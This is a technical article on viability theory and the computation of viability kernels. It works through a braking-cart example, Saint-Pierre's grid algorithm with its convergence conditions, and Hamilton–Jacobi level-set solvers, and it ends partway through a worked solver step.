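# Computing viability kernels: grid, set-based and neural methods and the curse of dimensionality

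## What a viability kernel is and why it has to be computed

A viability kernel is the set of starting states from which a controlled system can stay within given limits forever. The concept comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that evolve under constraints. Control engineers use it to find the states from which a vehicle or a chemical plant can still avoid failure. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems* (Coquelin, Martin and Munos, 2007) also mentions uses outside engineering, in work on renewable resources, fishing quotas and the eutrophication of lakes.

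The *state* s of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the actions taken from then on, determines its future. For a cart on a rail, these numbers are its position and velocity. The *control* u is what a driver or program chooses at every moment from a fixed set U, such as how hard to accelerate or brake. The dynamics f give the state's rate of change, s' = f(s, u).

Viability theory removes the control from this equation by gathering all the rates of change available at s into one set, F(s) = {f(s, u) : u in U}, and writing s' ∈ F(s). This is a *differential inclusion*. Unlike an ordinary differential equation, it can allow several velocities at each state, and a solution is any trajectory whose velocity belongs to F(s) at almost every moment. Velocity here means the rate of change of the whole state, so for the cart it has two components. *How Set-Valued Maps Pop Up in Control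 Theory* (Frankowska, 1996) uses the same form to describe systems with implicit dynamics, systems with state constraints and systems whose control is not allowed to jump.

The limits define a *constraint set* K, the states that the system may occupy. Everything outside K is the *failure set*. The *viability kernel* of K is the set of all states in K from which some control over time keeps the system in K forever. Coquelin and colleagues also describe it through exit times. For each starting state, they take the longest time that any control can delay the exit from K, and the kernel consists of the states where that time is infinite. From every other state in K, the system eventually enters the failure set, whatever control is used.

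A set is *controlled invariant*, or viable in the language of viability theory, if from every state in it some control can keep the state in the set forever. The union of two such sets is also controlled invariant, since each state can keep using the control that worked in its original set, so it makes sense to look for the largest one in K. This largest set is the viability kernel. Aubin introduced it in *Smooth and Heavy Solutions to Control Problems* (1985), at a conference in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan. He had noticed that equilibria and periodic orbits are all small controlled invariant sets, and wanted to know whether there is a largest closed one that contains them all. There is if the sets F(s) are convex and F satisfies some mild regularity conditions, though it may be empty.

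A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one control keeps the system in K. The stricter *invariance kernel*, studied by Quincampoix (1991) in *Invariance Envelopes and Invariance Kernels for Lipschitzean Differential Inclusions*, contains only the states from which all solutions stay in K. For a cart with a speed limit, the invariance kernel is empty, because full acceleration, held long enough, breaks the limit from any start. The two kernels coincide when the system has no control input and its equation is Lipschitz (nearby states have nearby velocities). Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, give the example of a point that circles the origin and must stay inside a square box. Its kernel is the largest disc that fits in the box, since a point that starts in a corner leaves through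 one of the sides. If an adversary such as a gust of wind also acts on the system, the control has to keep the system in K whatever the adversary does, and the kernel shrinks to what Mitchell and colleagues call the discriminating kernel.

### The tangency condition

We can check whether a set is controlled invariant by testing velocities at individual points, without following trajectories for an infinite time.

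It needs a notion of "pointing into K" that still makes sense at corners. A direction w belongs to the *contingent cone* T(s) of K at s if

liminf d(s + hw, K)/h = 0 as h → 0 from above,

where d is the distance to K. In words: for some sequence of ever smaller steps h in the direction w, the distance by which the step misses K shrinks faster than the step itself. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi came up with the idea independently in the 1930s, and according to *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* Severi complained that Bouligand had overlooked his priority.

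In the interior of K, the cone contains every direction, so the test always passes. On a smooth stretch of boundary, the cone is the half-space of directions that point inward or run along the boundary. At a corner of a square, it is the quarter-plane between the two sides that meet there.

The viability theorem, which Haddad proved in this form in 1981, is then short. A closed set K is controlled invariant if and only if

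F(s) ∩ T(s) ≠ ∅ for every s in K.

At each boundary point of K, at least one available velocity must not point outward. The necessity of this condition is easy to show, because a trajectory that stays in K cannot start in a direction outside the cone T(s). The theorem also shows that the condition is sufficient, which is more useful because checking velocities at single instants then guarantees that some trajectory stays in K forever. Nagumo proved the result for ordinary differential equations in 1942. If *all* of F(s) lies in T(s) and F is Lipschitz, every solution that starts in K stays there, and this is the test for the stronger property of invariance.

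Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990) state the theorem's hypotheses in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*. The sets F(s) must be nonempty, compact and convex. F must be upper semicontinuous, which means that every velocity permitted at a state close to s is close to one in F(s). Speeds may grow at most linearly with the size of the state, so that no trajectory reaches infinity in finite time. Convexity has a physical interpretation. A driver who switches quickly between two controls moves at roughly the average of the two velocities, and the theory requires that average to be a permitted velocity too.

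### The braking cart

A cart runs on a straight rail. Its position is x, its velocity v, and the driver sets the acceleration u:

x' = v, v' = u, with x, v and u each between −1 and 1.

The constraint set K is a square of area 4 in the plane of x and v. The system, called the double integrator, is a standard test case in control engineering.

K itself is not controlled invariant. At the boundary point x = 1, v = 0.5, the cart is at the wall and still moving toward it. The available velocities are (0.5, u) for u between −1 and 1, but the cone there contains only directions whose first component is zero or negative. No choice of u puts the velocity in the cone, because u does not affect the first component.

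Now suppose that the cart is somewhere on the rail with v > 0. Under full braking, u = −1, its velocity after time t is v − t and its position is x + vt − t²/2. It comes to rest at time t = v, a distance v²/2 further on. Weaker braking leaves the velocity at least as high at every moment, and hence the cart at least as far to the right, so no control does better. If x + v²/2 ≤ 1 the cart stops in time, and u = 0 then holds it where it is for ever. If x + v²/2 > 1 it crosses x = 1 whatever the driver does. Motion to the left is the mirror image. Within the square, then, the viability kernel is

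x ≤ 1 − v²/2 for v ≥ 0, and x ≥ −1 + v²/2 for v ≤ 0.

At x = 0.6 and v = 1, both values are within their limits, but the cart needs a distance of 0.5 to stop and the wall is only 0.4 away. Even with the brakes fully on from the start, it hits the wall after about 0.55 units of time, at a speed of about 0.45. At v = 0.8 the stopping distance is 0.32, so the last safe position is 0.68.

The kernel is the square K without two of its corners. Each corner has area ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6, so the kernel has area 4 − 1/3 = 11/3, or 11/12 of the area of K.

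The tangency condition confirms the curved edge. Along a trajectory with v > 0, the quantity x + v²/2 changes at the rate v + vu = v(1 + u), which is positive for every control except u = −1. On the curve, full braking is therefore the only control that keeps the cart in the kernel, and it moves the state along the edge. In the interior, any control will do for the moment. A driver who knows the kernel can therefore leave the control unchanged until the state reaches the edge, then switch to one that keeps it in the kernel. Aubin was interested in similar solutions, which he called "heavy", in which the control stays the same for as long as possible, as he thought it does in large biological and economic systems.

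The same parabola appears in other papers in different notation. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives it for a general braking limit, with stopping distance v²/(2u_max), and *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) uses it as the exact answer against which to compare numerical methods. The fraction 11/12, however, depends on the limits chosen. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the cart has limits of 5 on position and velocity but only 0.5 on acceleration. The stopping distance is then v², so a cart at top speed would need 25 units of rail, and by the braking argument the kernel fills only about 42% of the box.

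Many computations check only whether failure can be avoided up to a time T. The states from which failure within time T is unavoidable form the *backward reachable tube*, and its complement is the *finite-horizon safe set*. For the cart, this safe set equals the viability kernel at T = 1, because a cart that cannot avoid the wall hits it in less time than it would need to stop, and stopping never takes more than one unit of time. Most systems have no such limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take.

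### Why formulas are rare

Two things made the cart easy. The best control was obvious, and the motion under that control was a polynomial in t.

Adding one term to the cart's dynamics can change the edge of the kernel from a parabola to an exponential curve, even though the system is still linear, with two variables and an obvious best control. Coquelin and colleagues test their method on such a system, a "consumption problem" with x' = x − y and y' = u, where x is between 0 and 2 and y is between 0 and 3. They allow u to be only −1/2 or 1/2, but here it can also take any value in between. The best way to keep x from falling below 0 is to lower y as fast as possible, and the argument used for the cart applies almost unchanged. The edge of the kernel on that side is then x = y − 1/2 + ½e^(−2y).

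Coquelin and colleagues' second example, a tank in which two populations of bacteria break down waste water, is closer to the problems people want to solve. The state has four components, the two populations and the concentrations of organic substrate and volatile fatty acid, and the control is the flow through the tank, either off or on. The acid must stay below a limit because too much of it inhibits the bacteria that consume it, so more acid builds up until the tank turns sour and all the bacteria die. The growth rates are rational functions of the concentrations, and the right flow depends on all four components, so there is no simple rule like "brake as hard as you can". They approximated the kernel from 200,000 sample states.

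The tangency condition tests a candidate set but does not produce one, so the difficulty remains. Repeatedly removing from K the boundary points at which every velocity leads out usually makes no progress, and Frankowska and Quincampoix point out why. For the cart, the first pass removes the stretch of edge with x = 1 and v > 0, and its mirror image. The remaining set is no longer closed, and closing it puts the same points back, so the set never shrinks.

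Their algorithm, one of the first general ones, cuts away a small ball around each bad point. They compute a radius small enough that the ball cannot touch the kernel, based on how strongly the velocities point out of the set, how fast the system can move and how quickly F varies. They prove that the remaining sets shrink to exactly the kernel. However, the balls are smaller than they need to be. At the cart's corner x = 1, v = 1, their formula for convex sets gives a radius of about 0.03, while the nearest state of the kernel is about 0.38 away. A computer implementation would also have to represent a square with infinitely many balls removed.

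In practice, the computed set is an approximation of the viability kernel, and the direction of its error matters. An *inner approximation* is contained in the kernel, while an *outer approximation* contains the kernel, as every intermediate set of Frankowska and Quincampoix does. A *false-safe state* is one that a method classifies as safe although failure from it is unavoidable. The cart at x = 0.6, v = 1 would be an example if a method classified it as safe. Mitchell and colleagues insist on inner approximations for safety analysis because an outer approximation can include false-safe states and an inner one cannot.

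In *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) replaced continuous time with discrete steps and the state space with a finite set of points, as Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm also does. They proved that the computed kernel converges to the true one as the time steps and the spacing between points shrink. At any finite resolution, however, a kernel computed on a grid may miss safe states and include unsafe ones, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). By 1995, such algorithms worked on personal computers "for small dimensions", as Aubin and Frankowska reported in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*.

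## Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Patrick Saint-Pierre's *Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (1994) presents an algorithm that shrinks K by letting the system move for a short but finite time and then checking whether it is still in K. A whole strip of states fails this test at once, and closing the set does not restore the strip, as it would if only boundary points had been deleted. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) treats the method as the standard viability kernel algorithm.

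Suppose that time runs in steps, and that from a state s the system can jump to any state in a set G(s), the *successors* of s. The algorithm starts with K⁰ = K and repeats

Kⁿ⁺¹ = {s in Kⁿ : G(s) ∩ Kⁿ ≠ ∅}.

Each pass of the algorithm deletes every state that has no successor in the current set. These deletions can leave other states without a successor, so the next pass may delete more. Once a pass deletes nothing, every remaining state has a successor that also remains, so the system can move among these states forever.

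A state survives n passes exactly when the system can take n steps from it without leaving K. If K is closed and bounded and G satisfies mild continuity conditions, the states that survive every pass form the largest closed subset of K in which every state has a successor in the same subset. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre call this set the discrete viability kernel. On a continuous state space, the passes may never end, and each one operates on sets of arbitrary shape, which a computer cannot store. The algorithm therefore discretizes both time and space, and each discretization introduces its own error.

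### From continuous time to steps

The simplest way to get a step of length ρ is to hold the velocity constant for that long, which is Euler's method:

G(s) = s + ρF(s).

For the braking cart, a step leads from (x, v) to (x + ρv, v + ρu). With ρ = 1, a cart with v ≥ 0 moves to x + v and can stop in the same step, so it survives if x + v ≤ 1. The first pass cuts a triangle from each of two corners of the square and the second pass removes nothing. The remaining set has area 3, while the true kernel has area 11/3.

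The missing area consists of safe states. An Euler step moves the cart at its initial speed for the whole step, even though the cart is braking, so the method overstates the stopping distance. From x = 0.5 and v = 1, full braking stops the real cart exactly at the wall, but the Euler step puts it at x = 1.5.

Smaller steps help with the cart but not with every system. One exception is a point that circles the origin inside a square box, where the viability kernel is the largest disc in the box. An Euler step follows the tangent to the circle, so it multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + ρ²). For any ρ > 0, a point that starts away from the origin spirals outward until it leaves the box, so the plain recursion returns only the origin instead of the disc. This agrees with Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre's observation that plain discrete kernels can be made to converge to a closed subset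 of the true kernel, which may be smaller than the kernel.

### Why a slightly larger successor set keeps the whole kernel

The remedy is to add a small ball to each successor set. The ball's radius depends on M, a bound on the system's speed in K, and l, the Lipschitz constant of F, which limits how much the available velocities change from one state to another.

Take any state s₀ in the viability kernel and a trajectory s(t) that starts there and stays in K for ever. After time t it is at most Mt away from s₀. Its velocity at that moment therefore differs from some velocity in F(s₀) by at most lMt. Over the whole step, these differences add up to at most

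∫₀^ρ lMt dt = Mlρ²/2.

The rest of the movement is ρ times an average of velocities in F(s₀). Because F(s₀) is convex, this average is also in F(s₀). So s(ρ) lies in s₀ + ρF(s₀) plus a ball of radius Mlρ²/2.

The same argument applies to every later step. The states s₀, s(ρ), s(2ρ) and so on all lie in K, and each is a successor of the one before it under the enlarged rule. No pass can delete any of them, because the next state in the sequence always remains as a successor. The enlarged time-discrete kernel is therefore an outer approximation of the true kernel for every ρ.

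For the circling point in a box from −1 to 1 in both directions, the enlargement radius is about 0.71ρ². The Euler step overshoots the edge of the disc by at most 0.5ρ², so the enlargement is enough to bring the point back.

For the cart, we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, so M = 1 and l = 1. At ρ = 1, the enlargement is then 0.5 in each coordinate. The recursion now keeps every state with v ≥ 0 and x + v ≤ 1.5, and the mirror image of this set. The line x = 1.5 − v touches the true edge x = 1 − v²/2 at v = 1 and lies outside it everywhere else. The area rises to 3.75, slightly more than the true 11/3, and the extra area consists of false-safe states.

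### The cart on 25 points

On the grid, the square becomes the 25 points at which x and v are multiples of 0.5, and ρ stays at 1. If u is also restricted to multiples of 0.5, every Euler step from a grid point lands on a grid point or leaves K. The grid adds no error, so the example isolates the effect of the time step.

| Velocity v | Plain recursion keeps | True kernel holds | Recursion enlarged by 0.5 keeps |
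|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = −1 to 0 (3 points) | x = −1 to 0.5 (4) | x = −1 to 0.5 (4) |
| 0.5 | x = −1 to 0.5 (4) | x = −1 to 0.5 (4) | x = −1 to 1 (5) |
| 0 | x = −1 to 1 (5) | x = −1 to 1 (5) | x = −1 to 1 (5) |
| −0.5 | x = −0.5 to 1 (4) | x = −0.5 to 1 (4) | x = −1 to 1 (5) |
| −1 | x = 0 to 1 (3) | x = −0.5 to 1 (4) | x = −0.5 to 1 (4) |
| All | 19 | 21 | 23 |

The plain recursion wrongly deletes x = 0.5, v = 1 and its mirror image, the two states from which the cart can just stop at the wall. The enlarged recursion keeps both, but it also wrongly keeps x = 1, v = 0.5 and its mirror image, where the cart is at the wall and still moving toward it. It deletes only the corners x = v = 1 and x = v = −1, which are far enough from the safe states.

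The two false-safe points would remain even if the program used the cart's exact motion instead of Euler's method. From x = 1 and v = 0.5, full braking carries the cart to x = 1.125 after half a unit of time and back to x = 1 after one unit. The recursion checks the position only at the start and end of the step, when the cart is at the limit, so it misses that the cart goes past the limit between them. A shorter step reduces this error, but the effect of the grid then becomes significant.

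### When successors fall between grid points

If we halve the time step to ρ = 0.5 and keep the same 25 points, a cart with v = 0.5 moves by 0.25, to a position halfway between two grid points. It has no successor on the grid, so the first pass deletes all ten points with v = 0.5 or v = −0.5. A cart with v = 1 can slow down only to 0.5 in one step, and the first pass deleted those points, so it has to keep its speed until the rail ends. After five passes, only the five points with v = 0 are left. The time enlargement, now 0.125, is too small to reach the nearest grid point, so it changes nothing.

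So the successor sets need a second enlargement, for the grid. Let h be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Half the spacing is 0.25 here, and with distance measured by the largest coordinate that is h. To prove that the grid kernel covers the true one, follow a safe trajectory and pick the nearest grid point after each step. The chain of grid points has to survive the recursion, and it departs from the trajectory in three ways:

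- Each step starts up to h away from the trajectory.
- Because of that offset, the available velocities differ by up to lh, which adds lρh over the step.
- The end of the step has to move to a grid point, which costs up to h again.

A radius of 2h + lρh + Mlρ²/2 is enough to cover the time error as well. Djeridane and Lygeros use almost the same formula in *Approximate Viability using Quasi-Random Samples and a Neural Network Classifier*, but with a larger last term, Mlρ². They also start from all grid points within h of K, because a safe state's neighbouring grid point may lie just outside K. The true kernel then lies within h of the computed points at any resolution.

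*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) enlarges by a ball of radius only h + Mlρ²/2. A ball of that size always contains a grid point close to where the trajectory goes next. But it is too small for the argument above, because the following step starts from that grid point rather than from the trajectory.

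The grid kernel also lies inside the enlarged system's viability kernel, because a chain of grid points linked by enlarged steps is itself a possible motion of the enlarged system. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* calls the result an inner approximation in this sense. The approximation is inner only for the enlarged dynamics, under which the cart can brake harder than its real brakes allow. For the real cart, the same set may include false-safe states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* instead computes inner approximations of the safe states that hold at any grid resolution.

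The provable enlargement makes the approximation loose on a coarse grid. Djeridane and Lygeros recommend ρ² = h, which gives ρ = 0.5 for the 25 points. Their radius is then 0.875, while the cart moves at most 0.5 in a step, so every point is its own successor and the recursion deletes nothing. The result, all 25 points, is a correct outer approximation but gives no information about the kernel. Under the same rule, the recursion first deletes points on this square when the grid has 12 points a side, 144 in all.

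### The convergence theorem

Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995) prove convergence in two stages in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, the journal version of their working paper.

The convergence result for time discretization alone holds when K is closed, speeds in K are bounded by M, F is Lipschitz with constant l, and F satisfies the conditions of the viability theorem, including convex velocity sets. If each successor set is enlarged by a ball of radius Mlρ²/2, the discrete kernels converge to the true kernel as the time step ρ goes to zero. This means that the states in the true kernel are exactly the limits of states in the computed sets.

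The first half of the proof, the sampling argument above, shows that the computed set is never too small. The second half shows that no excess remains in the limit, which requires the enlargement to become negligible compared with the step. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre remark that the successor sets must be large enough to include the true motion but small enough to approach the original dynamics. A radius proportional to ρ² meets both requirements, since it shrinks faster than ρ.

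The comparison becomes easier if the enlargement is read as extra speed. A ball of radius r added to a step of length ρ lets the system move as if each velocity could change by r/ρ. With the radius of Djeridane and Lygeros, the extra speed is

r/ρ = 2h/ρ + lh + Mlρ.

It goes to zero only if the time step ρ goes to zero and the grid spacing h goes to zero faster than ρ, so the two discretisations are coupled. Refining the time step on a fixed grid makes the term 2h/ρ grow without limit, and eventually every point is its own successor. For Lipschitz F, the fully discrete theorem of Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre allows h to be at most ρ², so a time step ten times smaller requires a grid spacing a hundred times finer.

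The result also holds for *Hölder* dynamics, where the difference in velocity between two states is at most proportional to the distance between them raised to a power β < 1. For example, the outflow of a leaking tank is proportional to the square root of the water level, so β = 1/2. With time step ρ, the enlargement becomes lρ^(1+β), and the grid spacing h must satisfy h^β ≤ ρ^(1+β). For the tank, this means h ≤ ρ³.

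Convexity can fail when the controls are a short list of options. Kittel and colleagues study a model in which governments either let the economy grow at its normal rate or halve that rate. From some states, society can stay below the limit on atmospheric carbon only with a growth rate between the two. The computed kernel includes these states, with a policy of rapidly alternating between the two rates. Such a state counts as safe only if the real controller can switch fast enough.

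### How fast the error shrinks

The theorem does not give the error at a particular resolution, but Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre's numerical example is simple enough to work out the error by hand. A point in the plane drifts away from the origin at a speed equal to its distance from the origin, and the controller can add a velocity of size up to c in any direction. K is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The controller can hold the point only at distances up to c, so for c below 1 the kernel is the disc of radius c centred at the origin.

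From distance R, the best enlarged step ends at distance R + ρR − ρc − r. This is no greater than R exactly when R ≤ c + r/ρ. On a continuous state space, the enlarged kernel is therefore a disc of radius c + r/ρ, if that disc fits in the square. Its error is then r/ρ, which equals the extra speed.

The example used a grid parameter of 1/256. With h = 1/256, ρ = 1/16 and c = 0.5, the formula above requires about 130,000 grid points. The extra speed is 0.25, so the enlarged kernel has radius 0.75 instead of 0.5. Rounding to grid points can reduce the radius, but not below 0.62, and even then the computed kernel has more than one and a half times the true area. Plain Euler steps without enlargement would give a radius of exactly 0.5 on a continuous state space, but this result is particular to this system. The same shortcut fails badly for the circling point.

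Adjusting the step ρ does not help much, because a longer step reduces the 2h/ρ term in the extra speed but increases the Mlρ term. Their sum is smallest when ρ is proportional to √h, and this minimum is also proportional to √h. Halving the error in this example therefore requires a grid four times finer in each direction, with sixteen times as many points in the plane.

The algorithm does much worse on some systems. One example is x' = 1.01 − x, with no control and x constrained to lie between −1 and 1. Every trajectory moves toward 1.01 and crosses the limit at x = 1, so the viability kernel is empty. But the speed at x = 1 is only 0.01, so as long as the extra speed is at least that large, the enlarged system can stop there and the algorithm keeps the whole interval. With ρ² = h, the algorithm needs about 160,000 grid points before it gives the correct answer. Replacing 1.01 with a number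 closer to 1 makes the required grid arbitrarily fine, while M and l hardly change. Therefore, no error bound that depends only on M, l and the step sizes can cover all Lipschitz systems.

Known convergence rates therefore come with restrictions. Rieger's *Shadowing and the Viability Kernel Algorithm* proves that the algorithm converges linearly for a certain class of dynamics. The proof uses *shadowing*, the property that every approximate trajectory with a small error at each step has a true trajectory that stays close to it for all time. The computed kernel consists of starting points of approximate trajectories, and shadowing ensures that true trajectories stay near these over an infinite horizon, where small errors could otherwise build up. Rieger's doctoral thesis, *Shadowing and numerical analysis of set-valued dynamical systems*, gives explicit error estimates for systems with this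 property.

A true trajectory that runs close to an approximate one may still leave K by a small amount, so it also matters how much the kernel changes when K grows slightly. For the cart, moving the position limits out by a small distance moves the edge of the kernel by the same distance. For x' = 1.01 − x, moving the limits of K out by 0.01 turns an empty kernel into the whole interval. Böhm's thesis, *The viability kernel algorithm* (2016), analyses this sensitivity, mainly for dynamics that satisfy a one-sided Lipschitz condition. It gives several counterexamples in which the change in the kernel is not proportional to the change in K, and Böhm describes the conditions it finds sufficient for proportionality as rather restrictive.

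### Uneven speeds and unlimited states

The algorithm uses one time step for the whole grid, which is a problem when the system is fast in some places and slow in others. The fastest region determines M and therefore the enlargement everywhere. In the slow regions, the system may then move less in a step than the radius of the ball, in which case the recursion cannot delete any points there.

Kittel and colleagues ran into this problem in their climate model, whose three variables are excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. They divide each velocity vector by the sum of its length and a small constant ε, so that the rescaled system moves at nearly the same speed everywhere away from equilibria. The system follows the same paths as the original at different speeds, so the viability kernel, which depends only on whether a path ever leaves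 K, stays the same.

Economic output in the model can also grow without limit, so a finite grid can't cover its whole range. They therefore replace each variable z with z/(z_mid + z), which runs from 0 to 1. This in effect makes the grid finest around z_mid. They set z_mid to their estimate of the present state of the world, with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon and a yearly output of 70 trillion dollars.

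### The cost of a pass and when the passes end

In each pass, the program tries every control on a finite list at each remaining grid point and checks whether the ball around the result contains a remaining point. With ρ² = h, the ball's radius is roughly (2 + Ml)h, or 3h for the cart. Neighbouring points are 2h apart, so the ball holds about three points in each direction, or nine in all. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with 11 controls then needs up to 100 million checks per pass.

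The successors do not change between passes, so a program can compute them once and store them. Kittel and colleagues warn that computing and storing them soon require a lot of time and memory as the grid gets finer or the number of state variables grows. Some later variants store only a learned boundary between surviving and deleted points.

Storing each point's predecessors, the points that have it as a successor, avoids repeated work. When the program deletes a point, only its predecessors can lose their last remaining successor, so it needs to recheck only those. The total work is then proportional to the number of links, however many passes the deletions would otherwise take.

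The recursion always ends, because the grid in a bounded K is finite and every pass except the last deletes at least one point. The number of passes depends mainly on how long the system can stay in K before it is forced out. A cart that cannot avoid the wall reaches it within one unit of time, so on a fine grid the number of passes is roughly 1/ρ. For x' = 1.01 − x, a start at −1 takes 5.3 units of time to reach the limit. Deleting any point requires a step size below 0.0025, so the recursion needs more than 2,000 passes. Stopping early leaves a set that still covers the kernel but is larger than the final one. If the fully enlarged recursion deletes every point, the viability kernel is empty.

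## Hamilton–Jacobi level-set methods

At each grid point, a Hamilton–Jacobi solver stores the margin by which the system can stay clear of failure if it starts there, whereas Saint-Pierre's algorithm stores only whether the point was kept or deleted. The margin is negative if failure is unavoidable, so the edge of the safe set is where the margin changes sign. Because the margin varies continuously, a program can estimate where between two grid points this happens.

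### From a margin to an equation

The method starts from a *margin function* l, which is positive inside the constraint set K, zero on its boundary and negative in the failure set. For the braking cart, l = min(1 − |x|, 1 − |v|) is the distance to the nearest limit. The *value function* is the best worst margin that any control can achieve between time t and a final time T:

V(s, t) = max over controls of the minimum of l(s(τ)) for τ between t and T.

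If V(s, t) ≥ 0, some control avoids failure until T. The states with V < 0 form the backward reachable tube. Many papers count a margin of exactly zero as failure, which changes only how states with V = 0 are classified.

For a cart with v ≥ 0 and enough time to stop, the value is

V = min(1 − v, 1 + x, 1 − x − v²/2).

The first two terms are margins at the initial state, which no control can change. The third is the distance left to the wall after full braking. At x = 0.6 and v = 1 the value is −0.1, because the cart overshoots the wall by at least 0.1 however it brakes.

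Such formulas are rare, so a solver needs an equation for V. Dynamic programming supplies one by splitting the trajectory after a short time δ. The worst margin over the whole trajectory is the smaller of two numbers, the worst margin during δ and the worst margin afterwards:

V(s, t) = max over controls of min{ minimum of l during δ, V(s(t + δ), t + δ) }.

Now let δ shrink to zero. V can never exceed l, since the present moment counts too. If V is strictly below l, the worst moment still lies ahead, and V stays constant along the best trajectory. Its rate of change there is ∂V/∂t + H, where

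H(s, p) = max over u of p · f(s, u), with p = ∇V,

so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. If V equals l, the worst moment may be now, and the best control keeps V from falling, so ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0. One line covers both cases:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(s, ∇V), l − V } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s).

This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality*. The *Hamiltonian* H is the fastest rate at which the control can raise V by moving the state. The dynamics enter the equation only through H, so *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) estimates H from data.

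For the cart, H = v ∂V/∂x + |∂V/∂v|, because the best u is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of ∂V/∂v. Where the braking term 1 − x − v²/2 is smallest, the gradient is (−1, −v), so H = −v + v = 0 and the equation holds. Where 1 − v is smallest, H = 1, but the equation still holds because V = l there, which makes the second part of the minimum zero.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, reach an equivalent equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, by a different argument. If the game checked only the final state, a vehicle could drive through the failure set and still count as safe. They therefore let the opponent slow or freeze the motion, so that a vehicle that has entered the failure set can be held there. The zero in the equation is the rate of change when the motion is frozen. According to *Refining Almost-Safe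 Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), the two forms agree when V equals l at the final time.

### Adding an adversary

If a disturbance d, such as wind, also acts on the system, the Hamiltonian becomes

H(s, p) = max over u of min over d of p · f(s, u, d).

Suppose wind can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 either way. The last term of H shrinks from |∂V/∂v| to 0.8 |∂V/∂v|, as if the brakes had lost a fifth of their force. From v = 1 the cart needs a distance of 0.625 to stop, so its last safe position moves from 0.5 to 0.375.

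The order of max and min lets the disturbance depend on the control's current value but not on its future values. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin choose this order because any advantage it gives the disturbance enlarges the unsafe set. When the control and the disturbance contribute separate terms to the dynamics, as here, the order makes no difference. Treating the disturbance as an opponent can still be too pessimistic, because it lets an unknown but constant parameter, such as the cart's mass, change in the worst possible way at every instant.

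### Why V needs a weaker kind of solution

The cart's value function has kinks. At x = 0.375 and v = 0.5, the terms 1 − v and 1 − x − v²/2 are equal, and the gradient jumps from (0, −1) to (−1, −0.5). The function therefore has no gradient at that point, although the equation requires one. Crandall and Lions (1984) remark in *Two approximations of solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations* that Hamilton–Jacobi problems almost never have smooth solutions for all time.

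Ignoring the kinks lets in false solutions. For example, suppose wind can push a point along a line at speed up to 1 in either direction, there is no control, and the margin is the distance from the origin, l = |x|. With time τ = T − t to go, the worst margin is max(|x| − τ, 0). The function |x| − τ also equals l at the final time and satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0, but it gives negative distances near the origin.

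A *viscosity solution* must also satisfy a condition at the kinks. Wherever a smooth function φ touches V from below, substituting φ's derivatives into the left-hand side of the equation must give at most zero. Where φ touches V from above, the result must be at least zero. The function φ = −τ touches the false solution |x| − τ from below at x = 0. Its time derivative is 1 and its slope in x is zero, so the left-hand side is min{1, τ}, which is positive. Therefore |x| − τ is not a viscosity solution.

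Crandall, Evans and Lions (1984), in *Some Properties of Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, stress that viscosity solutions need not be differentiable anywhere, yet exist and are unique for a very general class of problems. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin prove that the sign of the viscosity solution gives exactly the reachable tube, assuming that f and l are bounded and Lipschitz in the state.

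### One step of a solver

*Level-set methods* represent a moving surface as the zero contour of a function on a fixed grid. For reachability, the function is V. The solver sets V = l at time T and works backward in steps of length Δt.

At each grid point it first computes two slopes in every direction, p⁻ from the neighbour on one side and p⁺ from the neighbour on the other. At a kink they differ. The simplest common scheme, Lax–Friedrichs, puts their average into the Hamiltonian and adds a correction:

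V_new = V + Δt [ H(s, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + ½ Σ αᵢ (pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻) ].

The correction, called *numerical dissipation*, acts like a small amount of diffusion. The value of αᵢ must be at least the system's maximum speed in direction i. Finally, the solver replaces V_new with l wherever V_new exceeds l.

The cart shows why these ingredients belong together. Its top speed is 1 in both directions. With grid spacing h and α = 1, the formula turns into a weighted average of V at the point and its four neighbours:

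- the neighbours in position have weights Δt(1 + v)/2h and Δt(1 − v)/2h,
- the neighbours in velocity have weights Δt(1 + u)/2h and Δt(1 − u)/2h,
- the point itself has weight 1 − 2Δt/h.

The solver chooses the u that maximises the average. Without dissipation, one neighbour in each moving direction would have a negative weight, and small errors could grow into oscillations. The point's own weight is negative unless Δt ≤ h/2, which is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy limit on the time step. When no weight is negative, the scheme is *monotone*, meaning that raising an old value never lowers a new one.

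Here is the first step at three points, with h = 0.1 and Δt = 0.05.

| Position, velocity | Margin l | Before clipping | After clipping | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.176 |
| 0.8, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

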